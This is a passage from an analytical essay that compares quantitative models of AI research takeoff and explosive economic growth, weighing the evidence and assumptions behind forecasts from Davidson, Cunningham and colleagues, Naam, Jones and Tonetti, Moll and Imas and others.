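Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, presents the most comprehensive of these models. The model measures AI progress in effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Spending on chips, chip quality and software quality determine the effective compute of the largest training run, which determines what share of cognitive tasks AI can do. Automating those tasks raises output, which pays for more chips. It also speeds up research on chips and software. Both effects increase the next year's effective compute.

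Davidson measures takeoff by AI capabilities, as the time from when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks to when it can do all of them. *the ai explosion might never happen*, a LessWrong essay that summarises Davidson's report, gives the median forecast as 2.9 years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

The returns to research in the model come from records of human work on chips and software. The gap in effective compute between 20% and 100% automation is another constant, but it is Davidson's best guess, a factor of about 10,000, and not an estimate from growth data. In recent years training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so effective compute has grown about 13.5-fold a year. At that pace it would cross a 10,000-fold gap in three and a half years without help from AI, and a millionfold gap in a little over five. Much of the speed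 in such a forecast can therefore come from growth in spending, which may not continue, and from a guess about the size of the gap.

### Whether better software is enough

Eth and Davidson considered a narrower case in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), where AI systems can do all the research on AI software while the number of chips stays fixed. In this case k, the response of research effort to technology, is 1, and growth accelerates by itself if the return to research is above 1. They argued that the return could well be that high.

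The evidence is thin, and both papers draw heavily on one set of estimates, by Besiroglu and colleagues, as Davidson and Houlden (2025) acknowledge in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, find that such estimates put substantial probability on values above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but rest on weak data and misspecified models. Davidson and Houlden use a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimate about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

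Returns just above and just below 1 lead to more similar outcomes than the word "explosion" suggests. If 1−φ is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 7% less time than the last with a return of 1.2, and 7% more with a return of 0.8. If the first doubling takes a month, a thousandfold gain takes about seven and a half months with the higher return and fourteen with the lower. Over that range, the speed of research on the day of full automation may matter more than whether the return is above or below 1.

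The prediction of infinite growth also depends on the form of the equation. These models make progress proportional to a fixed power of A, and Ord shows that any faster-than-exponential growth of this form must reach infinity at a finite date. If the yearly gain is instead proportional to A · log A, the growth rate keeps rising but A is finite at every date. Ord suggests this could happen if AI researchers learned a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number. This case is narrow, and researchers duplicating each other's work could easily cancel the effect.

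Limited computing power for experiments is a more practical worry. Eth and Davidson think it could slow the process but probably wouldn't prevent it, because AI researchers could run smaller experiments and choose them better. Whether they are right depends on how the computing power needed for a useful experiment changes. Suppose labour and experiments matter equally, as in Cotra's calculation. If the number of experiments stays fixed, a return of 1.2 falls to 0.6, and growth slows. But more efficient software may also let the same chips run more experiments. If each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of useful experiments, both inputs grow with A and the return is 1.2 again.

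### The AI Futures Model and its time horizon curve

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI companies automating their own research in 2027. One of the forecasts behind it extrapolated METR's time horizon until it was long enough for an AI system to replace the best human programmers. In one version of the forecast, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before.

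The pseudonymous physicist titotal objected that this curve had very little evidence behind it. METR then had only about a dozen record-setting models, and a plain exponential fitted them too. Such a curve also reaches an infinite horizon at a finite date by construction. If the next doubling takes d months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 10d months in total, however short the horizon is today.

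Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of titotal's corrections but defended the curve, saying the team had not chosen it mainly for its fit. He argued that a system that can do a one-year project probably needs few new skills to do a two-year one, whereas going from one week to two may take more. And if AI can eventually do everything people can, it will fail no more often than they do, however long the task, so its horizon relative to people must become infinite at some date.

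This is a reasonable argument that the curve must eventually bend upwards, but it doesn't establish when or how sharply. Suppose the horizon is 40 hours and doubles in 3.6 months, which are roughly METR's latest figures.

| Target | Doubling time stays at 3.6 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours (one working year) | 20 months | 16 months |
| 200,000 hours (100 working years) | 44 months | 26 months |
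| Infinite | Never | 36 months |

The curves reach a one-year horizon only four months apart, so data up to that point would barely distinguish them. Recent data don't support the 10% version. If each doubling had kept taking 10% less time than the last, starting from METR's January estimate of 89 days, the doubling time would have been about 60 days by November, instead of the roughly 110 measured on METR's changed tasks.

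The AI Futures Project released the successor, the AI Futures Model, at the end of 2025. It ties the time horizon to effective compute instead of the calendar. The disputed bend remains as an adjustable constant, which allows each doubling of the horizon to need a smaller increase in effective compute than the last. The model separates coding from research taste (the ability to choose good experiments) and counts the computing power for experiments separately. It then calculates when AI will automate coding and how fast progress will be after that. Its first version put full automation of coding a few years later than the forecasts behind *AI 2027* did.

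Kwa published a simpler version of the AI Futures Model, with only eight parameters, in *Notes*, METR's page of unpolished research. Kwa's version predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Because one model is based on the other, their agreement is not independent evidence, but it does suggest that most of the larger model's detail has little effect on the date.

If AI was already speeding up research in 2025, a horizon curve fitted to recent years includes some of that speed-up, and a model that adds a separate speed-up from AI counts that part twice.

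### Can labour replace experiments?

Testing an idea by training a small model takes both chips and a person or AI system to think of the test. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) ask to what extent more labour, human or AI, can make up for fewer chips. They derive two conditions for an intelligence explosion. Labour must substitute readily for research compute, and ideas must not get harder to find too quickly.

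Economists measure the first with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. At 0, the firm needs the inputs in fixed proportions. A common formula is

research effort = (½ · L^ρ + ½ · E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is labour, E is compute for experiments, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−ρ). Suppose both inputs start at 1.

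| Elasticity of substitution | Both inputs triple | Labour rises 10-fold, compute fixed | Labour rises 100-fold, compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.6 | 3 | 4.6 | 36 |

With an elasticity of 0.7, research effort can never rise more than fivefold, however many AI researchers a company runs, while with 2.6 it has no ceiling. But when both inputs triple, effort triples in every row, so all four elasticities would fit the historical data equally well if labour and compute had always grown at the same rate. Their actual growth rates have been similar. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold.

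Whitfill and Wu try to get round this by using prices. If compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers and companies respond by buying much more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6 when they count all research compute alike. But small experiments may not show what works in the largest models. When they measure experiments relative to the size of the leading models, the elasticity falls to about zero.

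The answer flips because training runs have grown so quickly. If research compute grows 3.3-fold a year and the largest training run grows 4.5-fold, the number of full-size experiments a company can run falls by about a quarter each year, and each one becomes more expensive. Research compute has therefore become abundant in total but scarce relative to the size of the largest training runs. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems right.

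Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments. A company could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute, though that would be costly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in place of people, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The past year may also be informative, because AI labour seems to have grown much faster than compute for the first time.

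### A threshold of 15 per cent

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a formula for research effort. They need only its response to a small improvement in AI, and their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is a product of three elasticities:

return to research × response of research effort to capabilities × response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The product of the last two is k in the earlier equations. Algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year, and staff and experimental compute have roughly tripled too, so the return to research is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

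For the response of capabilities they use the ECI. Across models, a 1% increase in training compute goes with a rise of about 0.065 points, and they assume that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. They define capability as the exponential of the ECI score, so that one point is one unit on a logarithmic scale and the elasticity is 6.5. (Another scale would change this number and the middle elasticity in opposite directions, leaving the product the same.) The condition becomes

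1 × response of research effort × 6.5 > 1

Research effort therefore has to rise by at least 0.15, or about 15%, for each ECI point. If training compute stopped growing and algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the ECI would rise by about seven points a year. To keep efficiency tripling without new staff or chips, those seven points would have to triple research effort, so each point would have to raise it by roughly 15%.

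No one has measured the response directly, but Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from the period since coding agents appeared. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's agent Claude Code, when AI's effect on engineers' speed was not clearly above zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey during that period, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in output, which works out to 9% per point. That is below the 15% threshold, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining.

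That conclusion is sensitive to how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, for which they list several estimates. Keeping their other numbers fixed gives the following thresholds.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest scale) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (initial training) | 1.0 | 15% |
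| 3.5-fold (whole development process) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (whole development process) | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, the estimated 9% would already be enough, but that row fits the other data poorly. With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, the model implies that the ECI would rise by 25 points a year if efficiency grew tenfold annually, and by 17 if it tripled. Epoch AI estimates that the ECI has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived.

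The 9% estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported fourfold gain is very likely exaggerated. The estimate also covers only human labour. If labour accounts for half of research effort, a 9% gain in labour raises the total by a little over 4%.

The share of a company's budget that goes on running AI researchers offers another check on how much they matter, because a company that allocates money efficiently spends on each input in proportion to what it contributes. Estimates from 2023 suggest that a rise of one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15–30% more copies of a model, though they predate reasoning models and could be well out of date. On these estimates, each point would raise total research effort by 15% only if running AI took between half and all of the research budget. No public figures for this share exist, but Cunningham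 and colleagues assume that it is still low.

### The return measured before the break

The most important caveat to this calculation is that the return of 1 is exact only on a balanced growth path, and Cunningham and colleagues want to detect departures from that path.

The change may have begun. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Suppose that running such models takes 5% of a company's research budget and their use grows that fast. Research effort would then grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold. If algorithmic efficiency still tripled each year, the measured return would drop to 0.73 and the threshold would rise to 21%. The true return could be unchanged, since results take time to follow effort. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this distortion by using the older growth rates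 for both effort and efficiency. Their estimate of the return therefore describes the old regime, and they have to assume it still holds in the new one.

The assumed link between efficiency and capabilities may break as well. The model treats better algorithms and more training compute as interchangeable, but a study by Gundlach and colleagues, which they cite, estimates that algorithms for initial training have improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some algorithms may be useful only with a great deal of compute. In the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability is

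C = min(A, T) · T

where T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability until A equals T, after which they do nothing until someone buys more chips. Even a perfect automated research staff would soon run out of useful work.

They also give a less discouraging explanation. Companies expected compute to keep growing, so they had reason to look for algorithms that work best at large scale. If chips became the limit, researchers might look for other kinds of algorithms and find them. Data from years of rapidly growing compute fit both explanations.

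### Twice the pace without self-sustaining acceleration

A feedback loop can double the pace of progress even if it is too weak to sustain growth on its own. Suppose hiring and chip purchases alone would triple algorithmic efficiency each year, and the product of the three elasticities is 0.5. On the new balanced growth path, the loop doubles the logarithmic growth rate, so efficiency grows by a factor of nine each year.

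If the company stopped adding people and chips, with λ at 1 and φ at 0, growth would halve each time efficiency quadrupled. Efficiency growth would fall from ninefold a year back to threefold after 11 months, and to 1.7-fold less than two years after that. If the product were 1.2 instead, growth would start at the same ninefold pace, double within 14 months and keep rising. METR's estimate of 1.9 is compatible with both cases, because Anthropic has never stopped adding people and chips. To tell the cases apart, an analyst has to estimate how much progress those additions would have produced without AI.

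The product also changes over time. Cunningham and colleagues think the response of research effort to capabilities is probably rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average can hide this rise. If the gain per ECI point climbed steadily from zero to 18% over those 16 points, the average would be 9%, but the latest points would already be above the 15% threshold. The true gains are probably smaller than in this example, but an average since early 2025 is a poor measure of the loop's strength at the end of 2026.

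It can also fall, which would turn an acceleration into a temporary burst of growth. In the earlier example, a training process has two equal parts and AI improves only one. For growth in overall efficiency to accelerate by itself, the rate of discovery in the AI-assisted part must respond strongly enough to the efficiency of the whole process. With φ at 0, the required elasticity is 3 at the start. Once the AI-assisted part is ten times as efficient, it uses only an eleventh of the compute, so further gains barely affect the whole, and the required elasticity rises to 21. A loop that easily met the requirement at first would almost certainly fall short by then, unless AI had started improving the other part.

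Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new architectures. They also distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter elsewhere. AI can improve AI with only the narrow capabilities, so AI research could accelerate while progress on messier work did not.

### Naam's case against an explosion

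The writer and futurist Ramez Naam gives the fullest sceptical argument in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He argues that AI is already helping to improve itself, but that this feedback loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". His chart of the loop's strength cites the model by Cunningham and colleagues.

Their numbers can easily produce a gap of that size. If running AI takes 10% of a research budget and each ECI point is equivalent to having 15–30% more copies of the AI, each point raises research effort by 1.5–3%, or a tenth to a fifth of what the threshold requires. On this view, the reported fourfold gains are mostly exaggeration.

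The strongest argument is that staff and chips have roughly tripled each year, and this has only kept algorithmic efficiency tripling. If that growth stopped, AI would have to make up for all of it just to keep progress from slowing. AI could therefore do more of the work every year without causing an explosion. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's other evidence: OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, and each gain in capability should produce a smaller speed-up than the last. Smith adds that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress is accelerating but each unit of it costs more.

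The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that automating tasks may not close the gap. Once people understand a piece of work well enough to specify it as a task, they can hand it to AI. That leaves them with the poorly defined work between tasks, which still limits the pace. His example is software engineering, where many teams now let AI write nearly all their code but ship products only moderately faster.

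Part of Naam's case now looks weaker. Naam wrote in September 2026 that there was no sign of runaway acceleration or, in Smith's summary, of any acceleration yet. Epoch AI had already found acceleration in three of its four capability measures, and METR's assessment of Anthropic followed in November. Neither shows that the loop can sustain itself, so Naam's main argument still stands. However, diminishing returns are not a separate objection from the threshold, because the return to research already includes them.

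The weakest step is inferring the loop's later strength from its strength today. A fivefold or tenfold shortfall is large if the response of research effort stays roughly constant, but if that response rises quickly as AI takes over whole projects, the gap could close within a few model generations. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in internal use is some evidence of such a change, though a share of compute cannot rise 100-fold many times. Naam also concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

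In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) disputes the idea that AI research is too vague to automate. He argues that it has many measures a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how fast it learns an unfamiliar video game. AI has quickly overtaken people in other fields with checkable answers, and Patel expects automated research to make as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6.

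Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, thinks this skips the hard part, which is defining a measure that a model can't satisfy by cheating and collecting the data to train on. Patel responds with a study of public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in initial training than better designs did, and the data improved mainly through filtering and generating synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields. This weakens Wu's objection for initial training, but less so for later training on open-ended work, where someone still has to decide what a good result is.

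Naam is probably right that, over the period covered by public data, the loop of AI improving AI was too weak to sustain itself. Whether that is still true depends on how research effort responds to the newest models, which only the companies building them can measure.

### What each model takes as given

Most of the constants date from before AI did a noticeable share of research. The main exception is Cunningham and colleagues' 9% estimate, which is based on engineers' reports about their own work.

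| Model | What it calculates | Main quantities held fixed | Period of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | Time from 20% to 100% automation of cognitive tasks | Returns to chip and software research; gap in effective compute | Before 2023; the gap is a judgement |
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Whether software progress accelerates with chips fixed | Return to software research | Mostly before 2024 |
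| AI Futures Model (2025) | Dates of automated coding and later milestones | Shape of the time horizon curve; weights of coding, taste and experiments | Horizons from 2019 to 2025; partly judgement |
| Whitfill and Wu | Whether labour can replace research compute | Elasticity of substitution | Before 2025 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Whether the loop sustains itself | Return to research; response of capabilities to efficiency | Return mostly up to 2025; gains from AI, 2025–2026 |
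| Naam | How far the loop falls short | Much the same as Cunningham and colleagues | Up to September 2026 |

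## Whether the wider economy would change regime too

AI research could start to accelerate by itself without changing economic growth much, just as cheaper computing did not bring the growth Kurzweil expected. Nordhaus (2017) estimates in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Yet US productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged only 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014. Nordhaus argues that an economy also needs labour, energy and materials, so making information almost free adds little to growth if information cannot replace those other inputs.

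Faster AI progress raises economic growth only if AI takes over work that people spend a lot of money on, if firms adopt it quickly, and if what it makes cheap can substitute for what stays scarce. Much of the disagreement among economists is about the last condition.

### Why spending shifts to what machines cannot do

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slowly improving services take a growing share. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applied this idea to automation.

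In a model by Joseph Zeira, output per person grows at g/(1−α), where g is the growth rate of technology and α is capital's share of income, which rises as machines take over tasks. If g is 1.2% and α rises from one third to one half, growth goes from 1.8% to 2.4%. Under this model, two centuries of automation should have raised both growth and capital's share, but both were roughly constant for most of the twentieth century.

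The model fits the facts better if tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Each newly automated task then adds to capital's share, but tasks that machines already do get cheaper, so people spend a smaller part of their income on them, which reduces capital's share. These effects can cancel, leaving growth steady and capital's share well below 100% even when machines do nearly everything. Likewise, a few research tasks that still need people can prevent explosive growth. Steady growth is therefore poor evidence that little automation is happening.

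### Weak links

A weak link is an essential task that limits total output however much the economy produces of everything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what happens if some tasks become infinitely productive and nothing else changes. Output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is the share of spending that went on those tasks and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table applies the formula to software, which makes up about 2% of US output, to half of all paid labour, which they use as a rough figure for cognitive work, and to 95% of the economy.

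| Share of spending that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third (cognitive work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Infinite software would make the country about 2% richer if σ is 0.5, and less than 2% richer at Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3. Most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks. Charles Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth cannot accelerate much until machines do the vast majority of weak-link tasks. But the theory leaves the size of the gain very uncertain, because plausible values of σ give gains in the bottom row that differ by a factor of more than 2,000.

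Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, with AI automating both production and research. In one version, machines improve relative to people as fast as they have in US private business since 1950, and growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Growth would be much the same for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or 3% of tasks always need people, so we could not tell from even decades of data which future was coming. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then rises from 4.2% in 2020 to 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040, and output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Actual US growth since 2020 has been well below that path.

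These results depend on an unusual measurement, in which Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines were doing in each industry in which year. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They describe the paper as preliminary, and its numbers have already changed. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites 13% growth by 2040 as their fastest case, but predicts at least 30% by then, on the view that automation will come sooner than they assume.

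### Labour that output can buy

The case for very fast growth is that AI could let the economy expand its labour supply by investing output, which would restart the feedback loop that the demographic transition broke. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give three arguments that AI could cause explosive growth, which they, like Davidson, define as growth of more than 30% a year.

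Davidson's argument that the wider economy would change regime relies on this loop. Another argument requires no technological progress. It starts from an estimate that enough computing power to match a human brain costs about $15,000. If an AI worker costs that much and is as productive as an average American, output can grow by 30% a year as long as society saves at least 20% of its income, which many countries do.

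The argument is weakest on cost. If the brain does ten times as much computing as Erdil and Besiroglu assume, which is within the range of expert estimates, society would have to save its entire income. Falling chip prices would make up the difference in about eight years. The estimate also leaves out the cost of robot bodies. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots at about $100,000 each. Adding one for every AI worker raises the required saving rate in their formula from 20% to 83%. The argument is therefore much stronger for office work than for construction or nursing.

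Erdil and Besiroglu's remaining argument uses the same kind of weak-link model as Jones and Tonetti but gets a very different result. Suppose AI makes 90% of tasks almost free and σ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a tenfold rise in output. Erdil and Besiroglu get a hundredfold rise because they assume that all the people and machines released from the automated tasks move to the remaining tenth and do those tasks equally well. If a third of the economy is automated and σ is 0.3, the same assumption raises the gain from 19% to 78%. Real workers would move slowly and imperfectly, so the actual gain probably lies in between. Annual growth also depends on how long the rise takes. A hundredfold rise averages 30% a year over 18 years, but less than 10% a year over 50 years.

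Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the world economy with the same loop as Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, in which more effective compute automates more tasks and the extra output pays for more chips. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, reports that the default settings give growth of 30% a year by 2035. They also imply that the best level of AI investment for 2025 was about $25 trillion, roughly a fifth of world output. Actual investment was far lower, so the world was off the model's path from the start. Erdil, one of the model's developers, has said he does not expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

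*GATE* could also underestimate growth, since it leaves out AI's effect on technology outside AI. Including this effect would often have sent growth to infinity, which the model's method cannot easily handle. A more serious problem for forecasting a new regime is that the model uses one constant for how well AI and human work combine, although *GATE* acknowledges that this relation will probably change as AI improves.

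Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth this century at about even. They caution against high confidence in that figure, partly because it requires "extrapolating economic models beyond their empirically validated domains". Besiroglu's opponent in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* similarly argued that a harmless simplification can become a serious error when a model is used outside the setting it was built for. Besiroglu replied that growth had also sped up with farming and with industry, but those accelerations do not provide the constants needed to model the next one.

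### Moll and Imas's case for slower growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep growing explosively, but they consider economic growth above 10% a year in advanced economies "extremely unlikely" within 10 to 15 years. They consider 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline.

They suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before thinking about growth rates. Being twice as rich sounds like a lot but requires only 4.7% annual growth. Annual growth of 16.6% would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This is a useful check on careless forecasts, but our sense of what is plausible comes from the current regime. A farmer in 1700 would have found it absurd that incomes could double every 35 years.

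Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory allows an explosion. They argue that it would require all of the following:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of on messy jobs, personal services or scarce materials.
- Someone can afford the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the value.
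- Automated research makes technology grow explosively.

If each condition had a 60% chance and they were independent, all five would hold only 8% of the time. But they are not independent, and at least one, an explosion in technology, may be unnecessary. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument from cheap AI workers does not depend on it. The extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, an Anthropic Institute paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), does not either. In that scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, although faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity and robots play no part. Most of the growth comes from automating a great deal of work in a short time, so it would fade once automation slowed, leaving the level of output higher but its long-run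 growth rate unchanged.

Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to their scenarios. AI raises output in 2030 by only 1.6% in the modest scenario and by 8.3% in the middle one.

The condition about spending is the strongest part of Moll and Imas's case because it restates Baumol's observation, which a long historical record supports. The usual reply is that the last tasks to be automated are the most valuable, so growth arrives late but is very fast. That requires AI to do nearly all physical and personal work too, which seems unlikely across a whole economy in 10 to 15 years. A baseline of 4–5% growth is therefore reasonable, but calling growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" is too strong. Jones and Tonetti stress bottlenecks as much as anyone, yet growth in their fast case comes close to 10% by 2040. Moll and Imas's public bet is also more cautious than their claim, since they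 bet only that growth in US output per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

### A 400-fold spread in forecasts

Cunningham collected 14 forecasts published between 2023 and 2025. In twelve, AI adds between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points to annual growth. In the other two, annual growth is 18% and 30%.

The lowest forecast comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who assumed that AI could affect 20% of tasks and that automating them would be profitable within ten years in 23% of those cases, or 4.6% of all tasks. With labour savings of 27% on each, productivity rises by about 0.7% in total over the decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different estimates into the same kind of formula and got almost that much growth every year. The 18% forecast, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, assumes that AI will be able to do every task within 20 years.

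The forecasts thus differ mainly in how much work they assume AI will do, and much less in their economics. The low forecasts are based on studies of AI systems from 2023 and 2024, which could do far less than today's. The high forecasts assume full or nearly full automation, which is the point in dispute. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the divide largely to weak links, but these matter much less to anyone who expects AI to remove them all.

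### Nordhaus's indicators and the Stanford tracker

Another approach is to look in economic data for signs of a regime change. Nordhaus proposed six tests for an approaching "singularity", which he defined as growth above 20% a year. In his model, growth takes off if capital that processes information can easily replace labour (an elasticity of substitution above 1). With an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years.

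Only two of his tests were positive. Capital's share of income had been rising by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000, and information capital was a growing part of all capital. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share reaches about 80%. At the recent rate, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. He concluded that the singularity was not near. But extending a slow trend by 85 years is a poor way to date a change that would break the trend.

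The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of the six tests and adds others. In June 2026, it rated seven of its twelve indicators as neutral, three as mild evidence of an economic takeoff and two as strong evidence. It found no decisive evidence overall. The last column of the table gives the most likely timing according to the growth models.

| Indicator | Nordhaus | Stanford, June 2026 | When it would move |
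|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of replacing labour with capital | Ambiguous | Not tracked | During, but estimates would come after |
| Productivity growth | Negative | Neutral | During, with a lag while firms reorganise |
| Capital's share of income | Positive | Strong | During, or not at all |
| Capital relative to output | Negative | Not tracked | Up before, possibly down after |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Positive | Two mild, one strong | Before |
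| Productivity growth missing from the statistics | Negative | Not tracked | During, but known only after |
| Output growth | Not a separate test | Neutral | During |
| Electricity generation | Not tested | Mild | Before |
| Total energy use | Not tested | Neutral | Before and during |
| Capital's share across a product's whole supply chain | Not tested | Neutral | Late, as machines come to build machines without people |
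| Real interest rates | Not tested | Neutral | Before, if investors expect it |

Early indicators rising while output and productivity stay flat would fit either the start of a takeoff or an investment boom that never paid off.

The "strong" ratings are weaker evidence than the word suggests. Stanford compares each indicator with the range expected if its trend had stopped in 2010, so an indicator can score highly just by continuing to rise. Both of its strong indicators, capital's share and the share of software and research in business assets, are continuing old upward trends without a break. Even if nothing had changed, about two or three of the twelve indicators would land in the mild or strong range by chance.

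Some of the tests may also fail to detect a real takeoff. In Jones and Tonetti's main simulation, growth accelerates while capital's share of income stays near 37%. The ease of replacing labour depends on which tasks machines can do, so even correct past estimates of it could be useless once AI takes on new kinds of work.

### What interest rates can show

Interest rates could give the earliest warning, because they depend on what people expect. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. Rates would also rise if capital became more productive. In a simple textbook model, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) equals people's impatience plus the expected growth rate of their consumption. If impatience is 1%, expected growth of 2% a year means a rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% means a rate of 11%.

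The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that the yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds was elevated but not clearly outside its historical range, so investors were not confidently expecting explosive growth within the decade.

Investors could still think a shift to much faster growth quite possible. In the same textbook model, a 10% chance that growth will average 10% over the next ten years raises the ten-year yield by only about 0.6 percentage points. Government borrowing or a change in central bank policy can easily move the yield that much. Growth that started after ten years would not affect the yield, and investors who expected the gains to go to other people would have no reason to save less.

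A rise in interest rates would be ambiguous too. AI companies that borrow heavily to build data centres push rates up whether or not the investment pays off, and fear of a catastrophe would also raise them by discouraging saving. Bond investors have no more experience of an economic takeoff than economists do, and nobody has tested whether bond prices would move before one.

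## Choosing and weighting takeoff models

No model of takeoff, in AI progress or economic growth, has a track record of forecasting one. A forecaster can still test how well each model handles past regime shifts, and can spread probability over several models.

### Four questions to ask of a model

The failures of past forecasts suggest four questions:

- Does one set of constants reproduce an earlier regime and also its end?
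- Which constants come from a period when the input that is now changing was fixed?
- How well does the model predict data that its builders held back?
- Which future observation would count against it?

| Model | One set of constants across a break? | Constants most likely to be out of date | Record on later data | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trend | No, it needs a new slope after each break | The slope | Good for most technology costs, very bad for training compute after 2018 | A pace that keeps rising through 2027 |
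| Hyperbola | It reproduces the acceleration but not its end | The response of growth to population or output | Too low for the nineteenth century, too high since 1990 | World growth of about 3% when the curve requires nearly 9% |
| Growth modes | Only with new constants for each mode | The speed-up from one mode to the next | With data up to 1900, about forty years late on industry | Very little, since possible dates for the next mode run from 1963 to 2162 |
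| Feedback model | Partly for the economy, untested for AI | The return to research | Too slow for 2026, if METR is right about Anthropic | A steady pace through 2027 while AI does ever more of the research |

None of the four models does well throughout. Hanson's growth modes reproduce two breaks, but each mode has its own constants, so a good fit to the past gives little reason to trust the constants for the next mode. Davidson's model of the economy does better because the same λ and φ produce both the long acceleration and the steady growth after it, though Davidson had to add the fall in fertility by hand. Models of AI improving AI have not been tested against past breaks. The clearest earlier break in AI progress came in 2024 with reasoning models, which used a new training method, and takeoff models of this kind do not generate new training methods.

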